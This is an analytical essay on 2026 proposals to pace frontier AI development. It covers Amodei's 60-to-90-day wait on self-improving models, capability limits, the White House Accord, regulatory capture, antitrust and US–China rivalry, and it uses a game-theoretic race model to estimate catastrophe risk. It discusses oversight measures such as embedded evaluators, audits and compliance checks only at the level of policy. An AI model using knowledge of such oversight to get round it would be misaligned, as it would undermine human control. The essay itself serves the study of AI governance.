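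The United States and China may already be too close in AI for such a pact. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States also withholds technology from China instead of offering it in return for restraint.

### What the proposals of 2026 would change

In July, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow development, which a common rule would need, but did not propose a limit. Amodei went further on 12 September. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of capable AI from the models of the time. They can learn a great deal from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

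Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Only the last two steps would limit speed, but the first could make those limits enforceable, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others.

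On 30 November, Amodei outlined a US law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. This self-improvement may already be speeding up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Business Standard describes the finding more cautiously, saying that the pace doubled over the past year and that AI's help contributed.

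In Gan's model, a common rule that adds a year to the takeoff period lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. If each 60 to 90 day wait delayed the next model by its full length, it would take four to six successive waits to add a year. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Labs would also still gain by hurrying everything the rule doesn't cover. The wait is therefore a weak version of Gan's rule, but it would bind everyone.

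In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligent systems can exceed human intelligence, and for safeguards before a system crosses each successive threshold. According to Business Standard, they argue that people may be unable to understand or challenge the decisions of a far more capable system, even if it is aligned. Their proposal is unusual because this reason for restraint would still apply if alignment were solved. They also want common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones.

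A capability limit would stop companies from using a safety breakthrough to increase performance. In the earlier contest between two careful companies, doubling the quality of safety methods left the chance of disaster at 39%, because both companies doubled their performance. If a limit had kept them at their old performance, the chance would have fallen to 22%. If the limit had doubled along with the quality of the methods, the chance would have stayed at 39%. A rising limit therefore reduces risk only if it rises more slowly than safety improves. Whether it does would be hard to judge, because there is no agreed way to measure the gap between human and machine capability.

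### The White House Accord and the dialogue with China

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each promises internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and lets each company set its own pace, although its text notes that lawmakers might later make the steps binding.

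In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by speeding up as it did before. The audits might still lead labs to use more of their computing power for safety. If every lab raised that share from 5% to 25%, the racing labs would also take more computing power from their customers and raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

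The accord could do more if alignment were solved. Competitors would then mainly need to know whether their rivals were using a known method, which an auditor could check. In the game where Oak and Pine each lose 4 in a disaster, either company uses the method if it is sure the other will, so a trustworthy audit could be enough, even without a speed limit. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn little from them.

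Amodei praised the incident hotline between the United States and China. Axios reported in September that the two countries had also agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue. Warnings about accidents could help each government judge how careful the other is, though neither a hotline nor a dialogue limits development.

### Who writes the rules

A rule that binds every company gives a lot of power to whoever writes it. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He argues that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not the officials who would control it, and he expects companies that can afford many lawyers to capture the regulator.

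One reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that the rules need not cover small companies. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the rules apply only to developers whose models could pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds meant to cover very large developers. This would protect a start-up like Argil, but not a young company growing fast enough to challenge the leaders.

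Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they obey the federal rules, to guard against a captured regulator. thezvi agrees on both points. Whether Anthropic would profit from the law doesn't settle whether the law is good. In Gan's model, the common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, so selfish labs would want it. But the calculation leaves out consumers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

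Competition law makes it risky for companies to write the rule themselves, because an agreement between rivals to slow down can look like a cartel. In September Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted companies to work together on voluntary standards in the meantime. Gan reports that the US Department of Justice weighs the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standards against their harms instead of banning them outright. The accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on standards, which the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned may raise antitrust concerns.

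Gan suggests treating agreements on safety and pacing differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Customers would wait longer for better models, but in his model the common rule raises the share of computing power that serves them from 45% to about 95%. If a government imposed the limit itself, companies wouldn't need an agreement.

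Competition law also keeps the number of labs high, which can speed up a race. In Gan's model, two racing labs use 11% of their computing power on capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%, while four labs use 95% and the chance is 81%. Mergers might therefore reduce accidents. They would also leave fewer people in control of the most powerful systems, which matters more if those systems reliably follow instructions.

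### Rivals abroad

An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to agree.

Partial agreement would still reduce the risk. By Gan's formulas, if two of his three labs adopted the common rule's pace and the third carried on at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would be about 40%. This would achieve about half the improvement from binding all three. But the lab outside the agreement would almost certainly win the prize. Governments that consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster would not accept that.

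Amodei says the American lead leaves room for a slowdown. He thinks the United States can protect that lead by limiting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, defending against model theft, and countering distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. thezvi thinks there is more room than Amodei suggests, partly because he doubts that a Chinese company that caught up would push the frontier much further.

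If the American lead is only six to twelve months, a domestic slowdown could last about that long before Chinese companies caught up. In Gan's model, a delay of a year achieves about 40% of what the full common rule would. Export controls could extend the lead, but they might also convince China's leaders that the United States wants to dominate them. That would raise enmity and make a wider agreement harder to reach.

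### Checking that everyone complies

A lab that secretly broke a common rule would gain if every other lab obeyed it. With Gan's numbers, a hidden lead of three months would raise its chance of the prize from 33% to about 38%. The temptation is smaller than in the formal race models where the most advanced team always wins, but it might be enough to make a lab cheat if it expected nobody to notice.

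Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. These evaluators can check whether a company follows the training and deployment practices it claims to. However, companies have already withheld some access to protect their secrets. thezvi also doubts that lawmakers could write requirements for risk reports that a company couldn't get around if it wanted to. He says that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework for California's law and treats another as the real one.

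Companies might also hire lenient evaluators. Anthropic's June framework would require an evaluator with no financial ties to the company. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework also proposes civil penalties for false statements and a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't choose the most lenient one.

Some rules are easier to check than others. To enforce a limit on research spending, an evaluator must tell capability research from safety research, but one experiment can serve both. To enforce a waiting period, an evaluator needs a record of which model did which work. To enforce a rule requiring a known alignment method, an evaluator would need evidence that the company had applied the method to the model it deployed. The company could provide this evidence without revealing how it made the model more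 capable, so it would have less reason to keep the evaluator out.
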